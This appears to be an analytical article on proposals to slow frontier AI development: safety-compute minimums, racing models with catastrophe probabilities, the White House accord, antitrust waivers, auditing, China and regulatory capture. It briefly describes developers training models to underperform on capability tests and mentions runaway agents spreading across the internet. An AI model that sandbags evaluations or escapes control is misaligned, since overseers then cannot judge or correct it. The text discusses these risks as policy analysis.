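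Publication might also lead developers to keep their best code out of safety experiments so that rivals could not copy it, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and allowing some redactions, then raising the minimum if the research proves useful.

Officials would also need to test models' capabilities directly to see whether the limits were working. But a developer could train its models to do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could often catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities.

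A limit on risk comes closest to the real goal. It would let a developer move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and reward it for choosing a slower but safer design. Requiring fixed shares of computing power gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, before that time is most valuable.

However, the suggested maximum is very high. If three developers each ran an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group points out that US aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose 1% because it thought the United States might not be able to go much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

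The estimates would also depend on a few assessors' judgment about something that has never happened. A hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power leaves less room for favoritism because it applies to everyone. In its first proposal, the group considered the risk limit ideal if officials could carry it out well. By December, Lifland was arguing that a risk limit is not the right way to slow down now. He also disagreed with Amodei, who sees more promise in capability thresholds than in limits on research computing.

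OpenAI favors another standard, a ceiling on AI's capabilities relative to those of humans, according to *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Once a model passes certain thresholds, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards are good enough before going further. Two companies can agree that someone should set the pace of development and still disagree about whether to measure time, computing power or ability.

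### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of control: internal checks on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the checks work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

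The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so an auditor hired on time may start work a month before the standards are available.

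In Gan's model of three racing developers, audits like these don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by getting ahead. At best, they increase safety work. When every developer raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if developers didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Combining the same safety work with a common rule on capability research would lower the probability to 4%.

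Gan probably exaggerates how much harder developers would race. In his model, capability research rises to 75% of their computing power and safety research takes the rest, leaving none for customers. His developers can do this because they earn nothing from customers during the race, but real ones have enormous bills to pay. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a fault and persuades the board to postpone a launch. Evaluators already inside every company could also later check that it obeys a speed limit.

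Gan also compares restraint by one developer with a rule for all three. Without any restraint, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Limit on capability research | Probability if one developer complies | Probability if all three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

At the strictest limit, the two other developers slow down from 50% to 35%. One developer's restraint then achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. Its sacrifice is still not pointless, because it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

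How rivals respond to one developer's restraint depends on the size of the prize. Gan assumes that the winner's prize is worth three times what each surviving developer keeps whether it wins or not. With three developers, a little restraint by one has no effect on the others at exactly this ratio. They would slow down if the prize were larger and speed up if it were smaller. Nobody knows whether the real prize is larger or smaller than Gan assumes.

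The AI Futures Project's minimums would also leave 5% for capability research, as in the 5% row. But the group assumes that published safety work would have side benefits for capability equivalent to another 5%, so the 10% row is a better guide. Both rows keep safety research at 5%, and the group's safety minimum is larger, which should reduce the danger further. The two groups' figures are not independent, because Gan took his 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

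Gan's other remedy is to publish every capability finding immediately, which removes the gain from getting ahead. The AI Futures Project would use the same mechanism to police safety research.

A developer that withheld one important finding, or published it three months late, would regain a head start, so someone would still have to inspect its private research. Foreign rivals would also read the published findings, so the AI Futures Project would require developers to publish all their AI research only under an international agreement. For a rule that applied only in the United States, the group would limit the requirement mostly to safety research.

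### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, even ones they consider good for the public. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety legally. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that under Amodei's proposal, governments would only need to permit the talks, not take part.

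The EU can't grant such a waiver because it stopped approving individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be limiting a danger rather than a safeguard, but they too would be agreeing not to compete on technical progress.

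American law leaves more room for such agreements. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies, under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. He does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, and a slowdown might not qualify as a research venture. The subscribers who sued four developers in September already argue that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money.

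The accord may raise a similar problem because its signatories meet to set standards. If Congress wrote the limit into law, developers would not need an agreement with their rivals. A waiver might still be useful in the meantime, but officials would have to keep talks about training schedules from turning into talks about prices.

Developers could also avoid some direct contact by sharing an auditor. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and all pause if any model fails. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models. The companies would not have to show each other their plans, though their promise to pause together would still be an agreement between competitors.

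### Finding what a developer keeps inside

Release dates are easy to check, but a rule that covered only releases would miss models a developer uses internally. In September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra while it used a stronger, unreleased model for mathematics. Fudenberg and Koh's theory also suggests that rivals find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they cannot see each other's internal progress.

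Most of the AI Futures Project's limits therefore depend on embedded auditors who can see how a developer uses its computing power. For some rules, employee interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough. Auditors could also use software that proves what a computer ran without revealing the company's secrets. The group thinks these methods would probably be enough within one country, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own machines to deceive auditors.

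Stricter limits require better inspection. If a rule allows 5% of computing power for capability research, a developer that secretly uses another 5% doubles its effort and, under Gan's assumptions, progresses about 41% faster. At his ideal limit of 0.06%, a developer that secretly used another 1% would move about four times as fast as its rivals. A moderate limit may therefore achieve more than the ideal one if auditors can enforce only the moderate limit.

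An agreement between countries would need stronger checks, since a government can build secret data centers and tamper with equipment before it is installed. The AI Futures Project recommends developing hardware that monitors traffic between chips and acting early to keep computing power within inspectors' reach.

The agreement would also leave out some domestic developers. Only six companies signed it, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is not one of them. A law could cover any developer whose models reached a certain capability, including one founded after it passed.

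### Would China slow down too?

The most frequent objection in the United States to a common rule is that China would not follow it, which is the argument Scott Bessent made against a pause. If he is right, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down, and a rival would build the same dangerous technology anyway.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped. Chinese developers have made much of their progress by training on American models' answers and using methods discovered in America, so they would slow down too. If they came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

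Data on computing capacity partly supports this. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The comparison doesn't measure either country's total capacity, though, and a developer can partly make up for fewer chips with better methods.

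A year is long enough for some rules but far too short for others. Amodei's waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, while Gan's ideal rule would add 51 months to the period in which AI overtakes human scientists. When Gan limits the added time to 12 months, the best common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, compared with 6% under the ideal rule. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a rule for American developers alone could be worthwhile even though most of the danger would remain.

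Lifland also thinks an agreement with China would probably be needed, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

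Amodei would instead protect the lead with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and agrees that the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. Better security would also help protect that lead. If China can steal the best American models, racing faster mostly means there are better models to steal, and developers that slow down to secure their systems could end up further ahead.

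Chinese officials have objected to this combination of cooperation and exclusion. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government called for AI to stay under human control and for tests that match the level of risk. It also opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Beijing and Amodei agree on human control and testing, but his coalition of democracies and his export controls are close to what Beijing opposes.

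Neither statement committed Chinese developers to any limit on speed, but the idea has drawn some interest in the Chinese press. When 凤凰网 reported on the American proposals in December, its journalists asked whether market competition alone should still decide how fast the technology advances, and they called in their headline for humans to take back control of AI. One newsroom's view is little evidence of what the government would accept.

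The American and Chinese governments both have an interest in keeping control of AI. Agents that spread across the internet would cross borders, and a government attacked by a runaway model might mistake the attack for a deliberate one. Around the time of the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could prevent such a mistake. Officials who have exchanged honest warnings may also find it easier to negotiate a speed limit, though a hotline cannot show whether either side is keeping to it.

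The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a danger of this scale needs a wider effort than Amodei's coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks, and a broadly based body with power to restrict the most dangerous systems. More countries would have reason to trust such a body. But the UN could easily take longer to create it than the year or so that an American slowdown might provide, so negotiators might do better to start with the United States and China and let others join later.

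### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

A company can also use regulation to hold back its competitors. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition can make the dangers worse. But he objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which is already winning, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

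Karpf is particularly suspicious of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that if Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators will depend on the company, and if nobody pays them well, they will end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

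These are strong objections to a voluntary scheme. Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin, but the company could withdraw that access. Amodei's principles would partly address the objections by making access a legal duty. A law could go further by having an agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all developers. It could also require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

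Who gains from a rule depends on its details. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company taking in $68 billion and 10% for one taking in $500 million. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, and a public testing service could reduce the cost for the rest.

Equal percentages can favor the leaders too. If every developer may use 5% of its computing power for capability research, a company with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much research. This problem doesn't appear in Gan's model because all its developers are the same size. A limit on the absolute amount of computing power would restrict the largest companies more, but auditors would have to watch for developers that split their work among subsidiaries.

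Of Amodei's ideas, the waiting period seems to do the least to protect a leading developer. It would restrict a developer whose new model was much more capable than existing ones, usually the leader, while a rival still catching up could carry on. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from liability. A company that wanted only to shield itself would more likely ask for a federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from liability.

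Karpf would still not let the industry design its own oversight. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold developers responsible for harm. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules. Legislators could act on both positions by using developers' technical knowledge while leaving the size of the limit, the choice of auditors and the penalties to people with no shares in the companies.
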